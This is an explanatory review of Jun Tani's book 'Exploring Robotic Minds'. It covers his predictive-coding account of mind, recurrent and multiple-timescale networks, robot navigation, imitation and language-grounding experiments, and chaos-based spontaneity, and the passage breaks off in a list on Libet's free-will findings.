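# Jun Tani's "Exploring Robotic Minds" (2016): what the book argues and how it was received

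## The question the book asks and the ideas it starts from

*Exploring Robotic Minds: Actions, Symbols, and Consciousness as Self-Organizing Dynamic Phenomena* (2016) is a monograph by the Japanese roboticist Jun Tani about how a mind could arise from the activity of a neural network in a body. Oxford University Press published it in its series on cognitive models and architectures, releasing the e-book in October 2016 and the 328-page hardback that December. Part I, "On the Mind", has five chapters on the ideas Tani starts from, and Part II has six on his robot experiments and the conclusions he draws from them.

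Tani came to the subject from engineering. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a degree in mechanical engineering from Waseda University in 1981 and nine years at Chiyoda, a chemical engineering and construction company. He joined Sony in 1990, moved to its Computer Science Laboratories in 1993 and received his doctorate from Sophia University in 1995. From 2001 to 2012 he led a laboratory at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan. He was a professor at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, when the book came out, and he has held a chair at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology since September 2017.

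The book's thesis is easiest to find in Tani's one-page summary for a roboticists' newsletter, the CDS Newsletter's *Hierarchical Predictive Coding in Autonomous AI and Development* (2017). He proposes that mind consists of phenomena that emerge from the "often conflictive interactions" between a top-down intention to act on the world and the bottom-up recognition of what then happens. Suppose a woman reading at her desk reaches for her coffee cup without looking, and a colleague has moved it. Her top-down intention includes an expectation of where the handle is and how it will feel. When her fingers close on air, this bottom-up information conflicts with her expectation, so she looks up and reaches somewhere else. Tani hypothesizes that the same kind of interaction also underlies symbols, the sense of self and free will, even though they seem remote from it.

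Nearly two decades before the book, *An Interpretation of the "Self" From the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (Tani, 1998) gave a reason for using robots to study the mind. Anyone who programs consciousness directly has to assume that everybody already knows from the inside what the word refers to, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had criticised writers on the subject for assuming this. Tani preferred to build simpler processes (perceiving, predicting, learning), let them interact, and check whether the resulting patterns resembled anything philosophers had reported about experience. He conceded that such comparisons might never be more than metaphorical, and that he spoke of a robot's "subjective mind" only as a metaphor. By 2017 he was less guarded, writing in the newsletter that robots built on his principles "could have subjective experiences, just like us".

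### Symbols, and what happens when they fail

Chapter 2 deals with cognitivism, the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, as in a computer program. The great attraction of symbols is that they can be combined, a property called compositionality. Given "reach for", "lift", "cup" and "spoon", a planner can form four commands, and with rules that apply to their own output (recursion) it can form any number. In an early Japanese paper, *認知と自律性の問題について* ("On the problem of cognition and autonomy", 1996), Tani followed the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in attributing this power to the arbitrariness of symbols, which combine freely because they are tokens with no substance of their own. But this arbitrariness also creates the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad named in 1990. If "cup" is an arbitrary token, something has to connect it with cups.

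Tani's standard example of the problem is a robot that finds its way around an office. A categoriser, a program that sorts sensor readings into types, turns the readings into labels such as "corner" or "corridor", and a finite state machine (a list of discrete states with rules for passing from one to the next) holds the map. This works as long as the labels arrive in the order the map predicts. But when noise makes the robot mistake a corner for a doorway, the machine has no rule for that label in that state, so it halts and the robot is lost. Tani argued in 1996 that a better categoriser only delays this failure. He added in 1998 that a special rule for exceptions does not solve the problem either, because no logical test can determine whether the surprise was momentary noise or a lasting change in the building. The woman at her desk briefly faces the same uncertainty about whether the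 cup has moved or she misjudged the reach.

Harnad regarded the categoriser as a strong candidate for solving the grounding problem. Tani replies that the link between a symbol and a thing can exist and still fail in use, because the symbolic and physical levels do not share what he calls a metric space. A hand can be three centimetres from a cup, but no distance can be measured between the symbols "left" and "right", so a small physical error cannot produce a small change in the symbolic plan.

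This seems right about the machine he describes, but it applies less well to other designs. When a robot that keeps a probability for each place it might be meets an odd landmark, it raises some probabilities and lowers others instead of halting. In *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality*, Tani (2009) instead objects that probabilistic models require the designer to divide continuous sensing and movement into arbitrary discrete states. Many did, but models that use probabilities over continuous quantities do not, and Tani's own later networks are of that kind.

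### What Tani takes from the phenomenologists

Chapter 3 turns to phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. The method of its founder, Edmund Husserl, starts by suspending judgement about the outside world. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) explains that, from this standpoint, it makes no sense to separate an external thing from our representation of it. The chapter covers direct experience, time, being-in-the-world, embodiment, the stream of consciousness and free will. *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating*, a paper on machine consciousness, refers readers to this chapter for an analysis of phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of things such as the colour of a lemon.

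Tani's earlier papers show what he wants from each philosopher. From Husserl he takes the question of how the continuous flow of time we live through becomes the series of separate events we remember. Tani treats this as a problem in building robots, because a robot's stream of sensations and movements has to break into identifiable pieces before anything can recombine or describe them.

Tani borrows Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter using a hammer. While the work goes smoothly, carpenter and hammer function as one. When a blow goes wrong, the carpenter notices the hammer as an object and himself as someone with a problem. In *Objectifying the Subjective Self*, Tani (2008) applies this idea to prediction, arguing that the self may exist while predictions come true but becomes conscious only when one fails.

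The psychologist William James compared the stream of consciousness to the life of a bird, which alternates between flights and perchings. Tani suspects that a mind's autonomy comes from spontaneous shifts like these. He also draws on the biologist Francisco Varela, who pointed out that chaotic systems linger in one state and then jump to another, and used this to explain how perception can flip between two views of an ambiguous drawing. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher distinguished a minimal self, a momentary experience, from a narrative self with a past and a future, and Tani hopes to show how the first could grow into the second.

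Maurice Merleau-Ponty is the obvious philosopher to cite on embodiment. Cheng (2026), in *Psychocerebrophenomenology*, credits him with showing that bodily engagement always mediates perception. In his 1998 paper, Tani gets the idea through Varela and colleagues' *The Embodied Mind* (1991), where he found mind described as a coupling between a process that starts in the world and one that starts in the subject.

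Of these borrowed ideas, the book relies most on the example of the hammer, which its user notices only when it breaks. This is a narrow account of awareness, because people also savour coffee that tastes exactly as they expected. Failed prediction may be one thing that draws attention to the self, but the example does not show that it is the only one.

### The brain, and robots that only react

Tani devotes the 38 pages of Chapter 4 to the brain. He covers the hierarchical mechanisms behind seeing and acting, how the brain generates and recognises actions, and how an intention can arise spontaneously and then become conscious. In this hierarchy, a slow, general activity such as making coffee governs quick, specific movements such as closing the fingers. In 2009 Tani cited behavioural evidence that movements come in reusable pieces. People making coffee sometimes grasp the cup when they meant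 to grasp the spoon, and these slips occur between chunks of action, not within them.

The fifth chapter, the longest, introduces dynamical systems and the robotics that grew up around them. The typical research robot of the 1970s and 1980s was Shakey, built at the institute SRI in California, which planned its actions by applying logic to a symbolic model of its surroundings. According to Tani, such robots could not tolerate discrepancies between the model and the world, and could not plan in real time. At the end of the 1980s, Rodney Brooks rejected this approach and introduced behaviour-based robots, in which sensing drives movement directly, by reflex. Tani sees this as a revival of an idea from the 1950s, when Grey Walter built a "turtle" that approached lights and avoided obstacles with a very simple controller. The idea also fits the psychology of James Gibson, who held that the environment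 offers an animal possibilities for action, with no need for an inner model. In *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*, Tani and White (2020) summarise Brooks's position as "no representation and thus no grounding problem".

Such a robot steers towards whatever it senses, so it copes well with a moved cup as long as the cup is in view. Tani objects that the robot forms no expectation about where the cup will be, so an empty spot cannot contradict it, and the robot has nothing that could count as its own view of the situation. In 2009 he wrote that after a while these robots come to seem like steel balls in a pinball machine, bouncing from pin to pin until they drop down a hole. He did not think more complicated reflexes would help. White and Tani (2017) repeat the complaint in *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches* and extend it to programs built only to pass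 the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge takes them for human.

Tani's 1996 paper gives a less impressionistic argument. Different places in a building often produce nearly the same sensor readings, so a robot cannot determine where it is from the present reading alone. Similarly, a hand resting beside a coffee cup feels much the same before the first sip and after the last, though the right next movement differs. A fixed map from sensing to movement must produce the same movement both times, so the robot also needs a memory of how it reached its present situation.

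### Networks that predict

The recurrent neural network supplies that memory. Some of its units, the context units, feed their own earlier activity back into the network. In its simplest form,

$$c_{t+1} = g(Wc_t + Ux_t + b), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = g(Vc_{t+1} + d).$$

Here $x_t$ is what the robot senses at time $t$, including the angles of its own joints, and $c_t$ is the activity of the context units. The network learns the connection weights $W$, $U$ and $V$ and the constants $b$ and $d$, and the function $g$ keeps the values within bounds. The output $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ predicts what the robot will sense next. Because $c_t$ depends on everything that came before, two identical sensations can lead to different predictions. The network can also use each prediction as its next input, which lets it simulate a whole reach without the robot moving.

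The prediction error is the difference between predicted and actual sensation, usually measured as the sum of the squares of $x_t - \hat{x}_t$. Tani's robots use it for two purposes, and the distinction between these purposes matters throughout Part II.

The first use of backpropagation through time is learning. If a robot reaches for a cup and misses, the fault may lie in how the movement began a second earlier. The method treats successive moments as layers of one deep network and works backwards through them, calculating how much each weight contributed to the final error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the network can predict the whole reach. This requires the network to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in any weight produces a small, calculable change in the output. In the newsletter, Tani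 gives differentiability as a main reason for building the entire system from recurrent networks, because an error at one point in the flow of perception can then spread back through the whole system. It could not do so in a system that combined different methods.

The second job, error regression, happens while the robot acts, and it changes the network's internal state while the weights stay fixed. As Tani and White describe it, the network keeps a window of the last few moments of sensation. It runs forward through the window, compares its predictions with what the sensors registered, and sends the error backwards to the internal values that represent the current intention. Those values shift a little, and the network repeats the process for a number of rounds before predicting onwards from the revised state. With the moved cup, the state that represents "cup on the left" fits the last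 half-second badly, and one that represents "cup on the right" fits better. As the state changes, so do the predicted joint angles, and the arm swings over. Tani's answer to the broken map is that the system need not halt, because the intention is a set of continuous numbers that an error can adjust gradually.

The remaining terms describe how such a network behaves over time. An attractor is a state or pattern that a system settles into from many starting points. A hand that ends at the cup wherever it started has a fixed point, and a hand stirring coffee has a limit cycle, a loop that it returns to after a bump. In a chaotic system, the rules are exact, but tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible in practice. In the textbook formula $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$, a difference roughly doubles at each step on average, so two starting values one part in a million apart lead to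 unrelated values after about twenty steps. Chaos is useful to Tani because it could let a network reach for the cup on one occasion and the spoon on another without built-in randomness or outside instruction.

Tani's 2009 account explains compositionality without symbols by combining convergent and divergent dynamics. Each chunk, such as grasping the cup, is a stretch where the dynamics converge. At the junctions between chunks the dynamics diverge, which allows chunks to be combined freely but is also where slips occur. An observer can describe the result as a diagram of states and transitions, but the network does not use such a diagram. Tani found this kind of structure in 1996 inside a navigation network, which noise could knock off course but which its attractor drew back.

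A defender of symbols might answer that a network with a state diagram inside it has simply implemented a symbol system. Tani's best reply is the network's recovery, because a symbol system behaves differently when something goes wrong. But Tani himself reported that the network generalised poorly in more complex surroundings, that it might not recover after straying from familiar routes, and that new learning damaged old memories. The claim in his 1998 paper that the grounding problem "may not exist" for recurrent networks should therefore remain tentative.

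### A subjective view for a robot

Chapter 6 opens Part II by proposing to engineer "subjective views" into robots, which the experiments then test. In practice, a subjective view is a recurrent network that has learned from one robot's own history of acting to predict what that robot will perceive. Two robots with different histories would make different predictions about the same cup. The view is the robot's own in that limited sense, and whether it is subjective in any stronger sense has to be judged from the results.

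The last section of the chapter treats the subjective mind and the objective world as inseparable. In mathematical terms, the network, body and surroundings form a single dynamical system because they act on one another at every moment, and whoever describes the system partly chooses where the mind ends. Tani and White cite the book for the resulting view of cognition as a continuing attempt to reduce the conflict between intention and perception, either by acting on the world or by revising the intention. For example, the woman at the desk can pull the cup back to where she wanted it or reach for it where it is.

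## The robot experiments of 1996 to 2005: prediction, the self and imitation

### A robot that plans by imagining its route

Chapter 7 is about learning to predict the consequences of one's own actions, and builds on Tani's work at Sony with a wheeled robot called YAMABICO. In *Model-Based Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation from the Dynamical Systems Perspective*, Tani (1996) wanted the robot to find its way around a walled workspace with no map, no labelled landmarks and no knowledge of its global position. A laser range finder measured distances in 24 directions across an arc of 160 degrees, and a fixed program steered the robot towards the most open space. Learning was involved only when a new opening appeared. The robot could then carry on (0) or turn into the opening (1), so a journey could be written as a string of zeros and ones.

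At each branch, the network received a compressed version of the range readings, the distance travelled since the last branch and the robot's choice. It had to predict the readings and distance at the next branch. Its four context units carried the memory of the route.

The robot wandered at random to collect training data, and Tani then tested it on ten journeys. Each began with the context units at random values, so the robot was in effect lost. Once its predictions had been correct twice in a row, Tani stopped it, had the network predict the next seven branches, and sent the robot along that route to check the predictions.

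| Steps in the training data | Average steps before the robot had its bearings | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 19.4 | 0.131 |
| 102 | 9.6 | 0.072 |
| 193 | 5.2 | 0.009 |

After 49 steps of experience, the network could seldom predict more than three branches ahead. After 193 steps, it correctly predicted new sequences. For the branch choices 1100111, it predicted that the robot would return to its starting point at the seventh branch, and the robot did so, driving a figure of eight.

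Planning uses the same network in the other direction. Tani specified a goal by the sensor readings the robot would get there, and the planner looked for the choices that minimised

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p_{\text{goal}}-\hat p_{\tau}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{\tau}\hat d_n^{\,2} + \mu E_m .$$

Here $\hat p_\tau$ is the predicted reading after $\tau$ branches and $\hat d_n$ is the predicted length of each leg. The method treats choices as continuous numbers while it adjusts them, so the last term pushes each one towards exactly 0 or 1. To adjust the choices, the method propagates the error at the imagined destination backwards through the imagined journey and changes each choice slightly. The search can get stuck on a mediocre plan that no small change improves, so Tani added a term that alternately damps and excites the search, making it move chaotically from plan to plan.

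In one test the search produced four plans. Two were nearly optimal, and one included a pointless loop. The fourth took the robot to the wrong place, because the goal was defined by its sensor readings and the readings at the two places were similar. Tani conceded that a random search through all the plans would have worked perfectly in a problem this small. He defended the use of chaos by arguing that random search would not scale up and that brains seem to use something similar to chaos.

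### A state machine inside a fractal

To see what the network had learned, Tani disconnected it from the robot, gave it two thousand random choices and fed its own predictions back to it as sensory input. He plotted the activity of two context units against each other. The points settled onto the same set whatever their starting values, which makes that set a global attractor. When he enlarged part of the plot, he found a nearly one-dimensional structure. Tani's lab describes the result in its *Publications* list as a structure like a finite state machine within a "fractal-like global attractor".

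A simple example shows how a fractal can represent a state machine. Take one context value $c$ between 0 and 1, and let choice 0 replace it with $c/3$ and choice 1 with $c/3 + 2/3$. After one choice, $c$ must lie in the bottom or top third of the range. After two, it must lie in one of four smaller intervals, and each further choice divides these again. The points that remain form the Cantor set, a standard fractal. A point's position records the recent choices: the latest determines which third it is in, and earlier ones determine its position at finer scales. An observer can call each cluster of points a state and draw arrows marked 0 and 1 between the states. Sugita and Tani (2005), in *Learning Semantic Combinatoriality from the Interaction between Linguistic and Behavioral Processes*, use the Cantor set to describe YAMABICO's network, though that network also had to learn which different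 histories lead to the same spot.

The effect of the toy's starting value also fades. After the choices 1, 0, 1, starting values of 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.744 and 0.759, so a gap of 0.4 has shrunk to 0.015. A similar effect let YAMABICO recover when it was lost. In one run Tani put an extra obstacle in its way, and its predictions failed after the second branch. He removed the obstacle as the robot passed the fourth branch, and after the sixth the predictions were right again.

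Tani takes this as an answer to the symbol grounding problem, because the network's states developed as the robot travelled, whereas a hand-written state machine is "parasitic" on meanings in its designer's head.

But Tani himself supplied much of the discreteness, because his fixed program determined what counted as a branch and reduced every action to a 0 or a 1. The network learned how these predefined branches connected.

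### Steady and unsteady phases

The chapter then turns to self-consciousness and a camera-equipped robot that Tani described in 1998. The robot travelled clockwise around a closed workspace and passed five landmarks on each lap: three corners and two coloured objects. It had to look left at the wall to steer and right to recognise an object, so it could not do both at once.

A recurrent network predicted which landmark would come next and where. Tani gave the robot a running measure of how well its predictions had matched what it saw. When the measure was high, the robot relied on its predictions and turned the camera when an object was due. When the measure was low, the robot switched the camera back and forth, gave its predictions less weight and took longer to identify what it saw. After every 15 landmarks the robot "slept" while the network trained on the new sequence mixed with its own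 rehearsal of old ones, to reduce the damage new learning did to old memories.

Tani ran three trials of seven such cycles. In two of the trials, the network predicted well for a while and then its predictions broke down, although nothing in the workspace had changed. When the network ran by itself during the good stretches, which Tani calls steady phases, it cycled through five states, one for each landmark. During the unsteady phases its behaviour was irregular and sometimes chaotic.

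The breakdowns came from a feedback loop involving the robot's body. When the robot predicted poorly, it looked at objects for longer, and it drifted because it could not steer while looking. It then approached the next landmark from an odd angle and missed or misread it, and the network learned the faulty sequence during "sleep". A network can also learn a short sequence in several ways. Given "a b c a d c a b c", it may learn a plain "a b c" and ignore the "d", memorise all nine letters, or become chaotic, with "a" leading sometimes to "b" and sometimes to "d".

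Tani measured chaos with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate. It reached 0.14 in one trial, which on the usual definition means that small differences double about every five steps. In another trial it was only 0.0011, so doubling would take about 630 steps, but the trial lasted only 105. Chaos that weak can hardly explain why the robot meandered, and the physical loop probably mattered more.

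After the third trial settled into a steady cycle, Tani added a corner to the workspace. Prediction worsened for about 60 landmarks, and the network needed several more rounds of learning before it settled into a cycle of six.

Tani interprets the two phases using Heidegger's example of the hammer. He argues that "self-consciousness" arises in the unsteady phase, when a conflict between expectation and the world draws the system's attention. He also cites Merleau-Ponty's point about illness, that healthy people pay little attention to their bodies until something goes wrong. If Tani is right, self-awareness comes and goes, which fits the philosopher Galen Strawson's picture of the self as a string of pearls. Hayward, drawing on Buddhist meditation, had asked what holds the pearls together. Tani answers that the self is the dynamical structure of the whole system, which lasts through both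 phases.

The data show instability that arose from the interaction of network, body and room, but they do not show awareness. The best candidate for awareness is the robot's measure of its own reliability, which Tani introduced because the system lacked an "awareness" property. But that measure operates in both phases. If monitoring one's own reliability counts as awareness, the robot was aware in both. If it does not, a low reading is no better evidence of awareness than a high one.

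Tani could reply that attention goes to the conflict only in an unsteady phase, but in the experiment the extra attention went to coloured objects. The carpenter notices himself as well as the hammer, and nothing in the robot corresponds to that. Tani also remarks that no "self" would be seen in a system whose path became permanently stable. This has the awkward consequence that the robot in the third trial would have been losing its self as it got good at the circuit, until Tani moved the walls.

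White and Tani still held in 2017 that the breakdown of anticipated patterns opens a "privileged view" on the emergent self. The breakdown certainly gives researchers a view of how the system works, but it is an open question whether the robot gains such a view too.

### One network for acting and recognising

Chapter 8 is about how a system can both produce an action and recognise it in someone else. The biological model is the mirror neuron, first described in October 1992, according to Bonini. The cells described were in area F5 of the monkey's premotor cortex, and they fired both when the monkey grasped a piece of food and when it watched an experimenter do so.

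Tani, Ito and Sugita (2004), in *Self-Organization of Distributedly Represented Multiple Behavior Schemata in a Mirror System*, proposed the recurrent network with parametric bias (RNNPB) as a mechanism that could do both jobs. It has a few extra input units, the parametric biases, whose values select which learned movement the network produces. All the movements share one set of connection weights. During training, backpropagation adjusts these weights for all the movements together and finds separate bias values for each, so nobody has to assign them.

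To act, the network holds its bias values fixed and runs forwards. To recognise a movement it applies error regression to the bias values, fitting them to what the other person's hand does. Sugita and Tani give a simple form of the update,

$$\Delta p_{\text{new}} = \eta\,\Delta p_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon(1-\eta)\frac{\partial E}{\partial p},$$

where $p$ is a bias value, $E$ is the squared prediction error, $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step and $\eta$ carries over some of the previous change.

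As an example with invented numbers, suppose a trained network with one bias value, $p$, predicts the height of a person's hand as $0.2 + 0.6p$, and $p$ starts at 0.5. The prediction is 0.5, but the camera shows the hand at 0.74, so the error is 0.24. Then $E = 0.24^2 = 0.0576$ and $\partial E/\partial p = -2 \times 0.24 \times 0.6 = -0.288$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and no previous change, $p$ rises by 0.144 to 0.644. The prediction becomes 0.586 and $E$ falls to 0.024. A few more updates bring $p$ close to 0.9, where the error is zero.

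If the same bias value also sets the robot's arm angle, at $0.9 - 0.5p$, the update that improved the prediction also moves the arm command from 0.65 to 0.578, so the robot begins to imitate the movement as it recognises it. The networks in the actual experiments were nonlinear, had several bias values and summed errors over a window of recent moments.

Ito and Tani (2004) tried this on QRIO, a small humanoid made by Sony, in *On-line imitative interaction with a humanoid robot using a dynamic neural network*. The network had four bias units and learned three repeating arm movements. A person then performed each movement for about 20 seconds. Whenever the person switched movements, the bias values shifted and the robot fell out of sync, but it was back in time with the person within several time steps. Each movement was a separate limit cycle in the network, with much the same shape whether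 the network ran alone or followed the person.

The experiment shows that one set of values can serve for both acting and recognising. It does not explain how an animal comes to match the sight of another body to the feel of its own, because the researchers supplied that match. They measured a person's arm positions, converted them into joint angles for the robot and trained the network on the pairs.

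Tani and colleagues also admit that their robot repeated trajectories, whereas many mirror neurons seem to respond to the goal of an action. Gergely Csibra's chapter *Action mirroring and action understanding* raises a more basic difficulty by arguing that the brain first interprets an action outside the motor system, and that mirroring then reconstructs the movement to anticipate what comes next. RNNPB predicts movements but has no separate process for interpreting actions, so if Csibra is right, it models only the later part of what happens when one animal watches another.

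A network that stores all its movements in one set of weights can also produce movements it was never taught. Tani and colleagues taught a robot arm three reaching movements and two repeating ones, then varied the bias values between and beyond those it had learned. The arm's final position changed fairly smoothly among the reaching movements, so the network could produce sensible new reaches, but among the repeating movements a tiny change in a bias value could produce a very different motion. Tani and colleagues welcome this as a source of variety, and QRIO often did unexpected things when people showed it unfamiliar gestures. Using a separate module for each movement would avoid interference between memories, but it would make generalising from one movement to another difficult.

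### Sentences the robot had not learned

Sugita and Tani joined two of these networks, one for sentences and one for actions. Their wheeled robot had a camera and an arm and faced a red object on the left, a blue one in the centre and a green one on the right. It learned to point at, push and hit each object, nine actions in all. The nine-word vocabulary consisted of three verbs, three colours and three positions. The objects stayed in the same order, so "push red" and "push left" meant the same thing, and the 18 possible sentences described only nine actions.

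The researchers trained the language network on 14 sentences and withheld "point green", "point right", "push red" and "push left". They steered the robot by hand through ten slightly different examples of each action. In each training round, the bias values for a sentence and for its matching action moved a little closer together. To test the robot, the researchers gave it a sentence, used error regression in the language network to find bias values, and copied these into the action network. The robot acted correctly on all 18 sentences, including the four withheld from training.

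Its success on the withheld four came from the arrangement of the bias values. When Sugita and Tani plotted them, the six sentences for each verb formed nearly the same shape, in a different place for each verb. In symbols,

$$p(\text{verb}, \text{noun}) \approx a_{\text{verb}} + b_{\text{noun}}.$$

The step from "hit blue" to "hit red" is therefore about the same as the step from "push blue" to "push red", which puts the unfamiliar "push red" in the right place. When the researchers trained the action network alone, the nine actions formed nine clusters with no such pattern, so the regularity came from the language. The actions also influenced how the sentences were arranged, since sentences with "red" and "left" ended up close together only because they called for the same actions.

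Like Tani in 1998, Sugita and Tani doubt that symbol grounding is a real problem for such networks. They add that a sentence's meaning cannot be divided into the meanings of its words, but their own plots count against this. If changing "blue" to "red" has nearly the same effect after every verb, that effect is a good candidate for what the word contributes. The experiment does support the claim that a network can find such parts without a designer defining them in advance, whereas rival systems of the time needed a designer to do so.

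The experiment was small, and performance gradually declined when the researchers withheld more than four sentences. The robot had practised every action beforehand, including the two whose sentences it had not been trained on. It could match a new sentence to an action it already knew, but it had not yet combined familiar parts into a new action.

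## The robot experiments of 2008 to 2011 and the book's account of free will and consciousness

### Fast and slow units

In chapter 9 Tani considers how a network could find reusable movements, such as reaching and grasping, in a continuous stream of activity and combine them in new ways. Sugita and Tani's robot had not done this. Earlier models gave each movement its own module and added a higher module to switch between them. But similar movements have to share a module for practice at one to improve the other, while dividing the activity cleanly into parts requires separate modules. In *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, Yamashita and Tani (2008) replaced the modules with a single network whose units ran at different speeds, called the multiple-timescale recurrent network (MTRNN).

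Each unit has an internal state $u$, which changes from one step to the next by the rule

$$u_n = \left(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\right)u_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\tau}\bigl(Wf(u_{n-1}) + I\bigr).$$

Here $W$ holds the connection weights, $f$ keeps activity within bounds and $I$ is a constant. The time constant $\tau$ sets how much of its old state a unit keeps and how much it takes from incoming signals. The fast units had a time constant of 5 and the slow units one of 70, and each step lasted 150 milliseconds. After ten steps, or a second and a half, a fast unit retains $(1-1/5)^{10}$ of its original state, about 11 per cent. A slow unit retains $(1-1/70)^{10}$, about 87 per cent, and takes about seven seconds to lose half. New signals can restore or overwrite what fades, but the slow units are better suited to holding the goal of a whole routine while the fast units follow the hands' movements.

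The robot was a Sony humanoid about 50 centimetres tall, with a nine-centimetre block on a bench in front of it. An experimenter guided its hands through five routines: moving the block up and down three times, left and right three times, or backward and forward three times, touching it with one hand, and clapping three times. The robot learned every routine except clapping with the block in five different places. The researchers gave the slow units a different starting state for each routine, and this was the only instruction the network received. They trained five networks from different random weights. Four performed every routine correctly in every place, and the fifth failed once in 21 tests.

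The fast units' activity repeated each time the robot lifted the block, and its pattern shifted when the block stood elsewhere. The slow units' activity changed gradually, showed no trace of the repetitions and was nearly the same wherever the block stood. The fast units therefore seemed to encode the movements, and the slow units their order. To test this, Yamashita and Tani froze all the weights except those of the slow units' connections and taught the robot two new routines, including one in which it lifted the block three times and then moved it from side to side three times. The robot learned both perfectly, and the fast units' activity during each movement kept its old form.

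Yamashita and Tani also trained networks whose slow units changed faster, with a time constant of 5 or 10 instead of 70. These networks had significantly higher error on the original five routines. With a time constant of 5, which made both groups of units equally fast, the disadvantage appeared to be much larger on the new combinations. Yamashita and Tani explain that a fast unit loses information about the goal before the next junction between movements, so it cannot predict which movement comes next. Training to reduce the resulting error leads the slow units to preserve that information.

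The designers contributed to this hierarchy. They chose the speeds, cut the slow units off from direct sensory input, and gave each routine the same starting state wherever the block was. Yamashita and Tani acknowledge that the last two choices may have helped. But both stayed the same when the speeds were changed, so they cannot explain why the network did worse with equal speeds.

The result may also help explain how the motor areas of the cortex can seem to work as a hierarchy even though they have connections in both directions and most of them also project directly to the spinal cord. Differences in speed could produce a hierarchy in what the areas do without a matching hierarchy in the wiring. Yamashita and Tani's network had only 180 units, and they offer this as a very general comparison.

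### A robot that learned to vary its actions

In 2008 the researchers selected the robot's routine by setting the slow units' starting state. Chapter 10 is about where a choice could come from when nobody makes it for the robot. In *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011) had an assistant guide a humanoid robot's hands to repeatedly grasp a block, move it and let go. The block could be in the centre or six centimetres to the left or right. Each time, the assistant moved it to one of the other two positions, choosing at random with equal probability. The recordings did not mark where one move ended and the next began.

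The network had three levels. At the bottom, 16 small networks with a time constant of 2 learned fragments of movement such as reaching for the block or picking it up. A middle level with a time constant of 20 selected which of them controlled the robot, and a top level influenced the middle one. This design brought back some of the modules that Yamashita and Tani had removed, and the researchers trained the bottom level before the other two, so the separation between movements and their order was partly built in. The researchers varied the time constant of the top level, setting it to 20, 50 or 100, and trained 100 networks for each value.

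When the networks ran on their own predictions, without the robot, they moved the imagined block in an irregular order under all three conditions. They produced sequences that were not in the training data. When the researchers changed the probabilities in the training data, the networks reproduced the new probabilities too. The networks had no source of randomness, so the irregularity had to come from their chaotic dynamics. Jun Tani's lab describes a 1995 forerunner in which Tani and Fukumura trained a network on random strings of symbols that followed a grammar, and it learned to generate such strings through chaos.

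Differences appeared when the networks controlled the physical robot, and when the researchers measured where the chaos was. As in the 1998 experiment, they used the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when a system is chaotic.

| Time constant of the top level | Average success in moving the block without dropping it | Mean exponent, whole network | Mean exponent, top level | Networks with a positive exponent at the top level |
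|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51% | 0.0055 | −0.0051 | 5% |
| 50 | 75% | 0.0037 | −0.0001 | 57% |
| 100 | 78% | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 94% |

When the top level's time constant was 20, most of the networks were chaotic as a whole, but the chaos was not concentrated in the top level. At 100, it was concentrated there, and the middle level had a negative exponent in every network. Namikawa and colleagues conclude that keeping chaos away from the levels that control the hands makes movement more reliable. They also deleted the top level from trained networks. Networks in which its time constant had been 100 could still make each single move but were much worse at combining moves. Those in which it had been 20 or 50 also got worse at the single moves.

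The chaos in the top level was weak. With an exponent of 0.0005, a small difference takes about 1,300 steps to double, even longer than in the 1998 trial where chaos seemed too weak to explain the robot's wandering. This measurement is more secure because the researchers used runs of 100,000 steps, but an average over that many steps can hide much faster separation at the moments when the next move is settled. The deletion test is better evidence than the exponent that the top level was responsible for the order of the moves.

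Shorter training sequences also made chaos less likely. A network without chaos often repeated what it had learned and then settled into a fixed state. The robot therefore learned its varied behavior through long exposure to an assistant who chose at random.

A random number generator could have produced the same variety, but Namikawa and colleagues argue for chaos because it lets one deterministic network carry out a short fixed plan and then improvise. From a remembered starting state, the robot repeated a trained sequence for 7.3 moves on average before departing from it. A model built on transition probabilities would need a separate store for fixed plans. The argument from simplicity is reasonable, but it does not rule out a network that combines remembered starting states with some noise. An observer counting left and right moves could not distinguish the two networks.

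### Libet's delay

Tani connects this robot with a famous experiment on people. In the 1980s, the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet recorded electrical activity from the scalps of volunteers who moved whenever they felt like it. They watched a clock and reported when they had first felt the urge to move. As Libet recounts in *Do We Have Free Will?*, a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential begins several hundred milliseconds before a voluntary act, and it began before the reported time of the urge. Namikawa and colleagues also cite a later brain-imaging study by Soon and colleagues, who found that activity up to seven seconds before a conscious decision helped predict whether a person would press a left or a right button.

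Many people took Libet's result to mean that the brain makes a decision before the person is conscious of it. The philosopher Adina Roskies, who reviewed more recent research, told Dartmouth (2021) that a new interpretation explains the data while "undermining all the reasons to think it challenges free will".

Libet's curve is an average over many movements. If brain activity drifts up and down, and a movement follows whenever it gets high enough, the recordings that end in a movement will show a gradual rise on average, even if no decision took place when the rise began. Tani's account of spontaneity could then be correct, but Libet's delay would be weaker evidence that awareness comes late.

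### From chaos to awareness

In *Cognitive Neurorobotics Study Using Predictive Coding Framework*, Tani explains the delay in four steps. *Artificial consciousness* (2023), a paper on ethical AI, attributes the same basic account to chapter 10 of the book.

1. Activity in slow circuits fluctuates chaotically until it passes a threshold and starts an intention to move, of which the person is not yet aware. The 2011 experiment showed that a trained network can generate choices through chaos. Whether brains do so is a hypothesis, which Namikawa and colleagues hoped to test by recording from many neurons at once in animals acting spontaneously. The absence of awareness comes from Libet's volunteers, since the robot had no way to report any.

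2. The intention reaches parts of the brain that are busy with the body and its surroundings, and conflicts with what is going on there. In a robot, this conflict is the prediction error, which researchers can measure. Tani suggests that in people it arises in the parietal cortex, but the robots cannot confirm the location.

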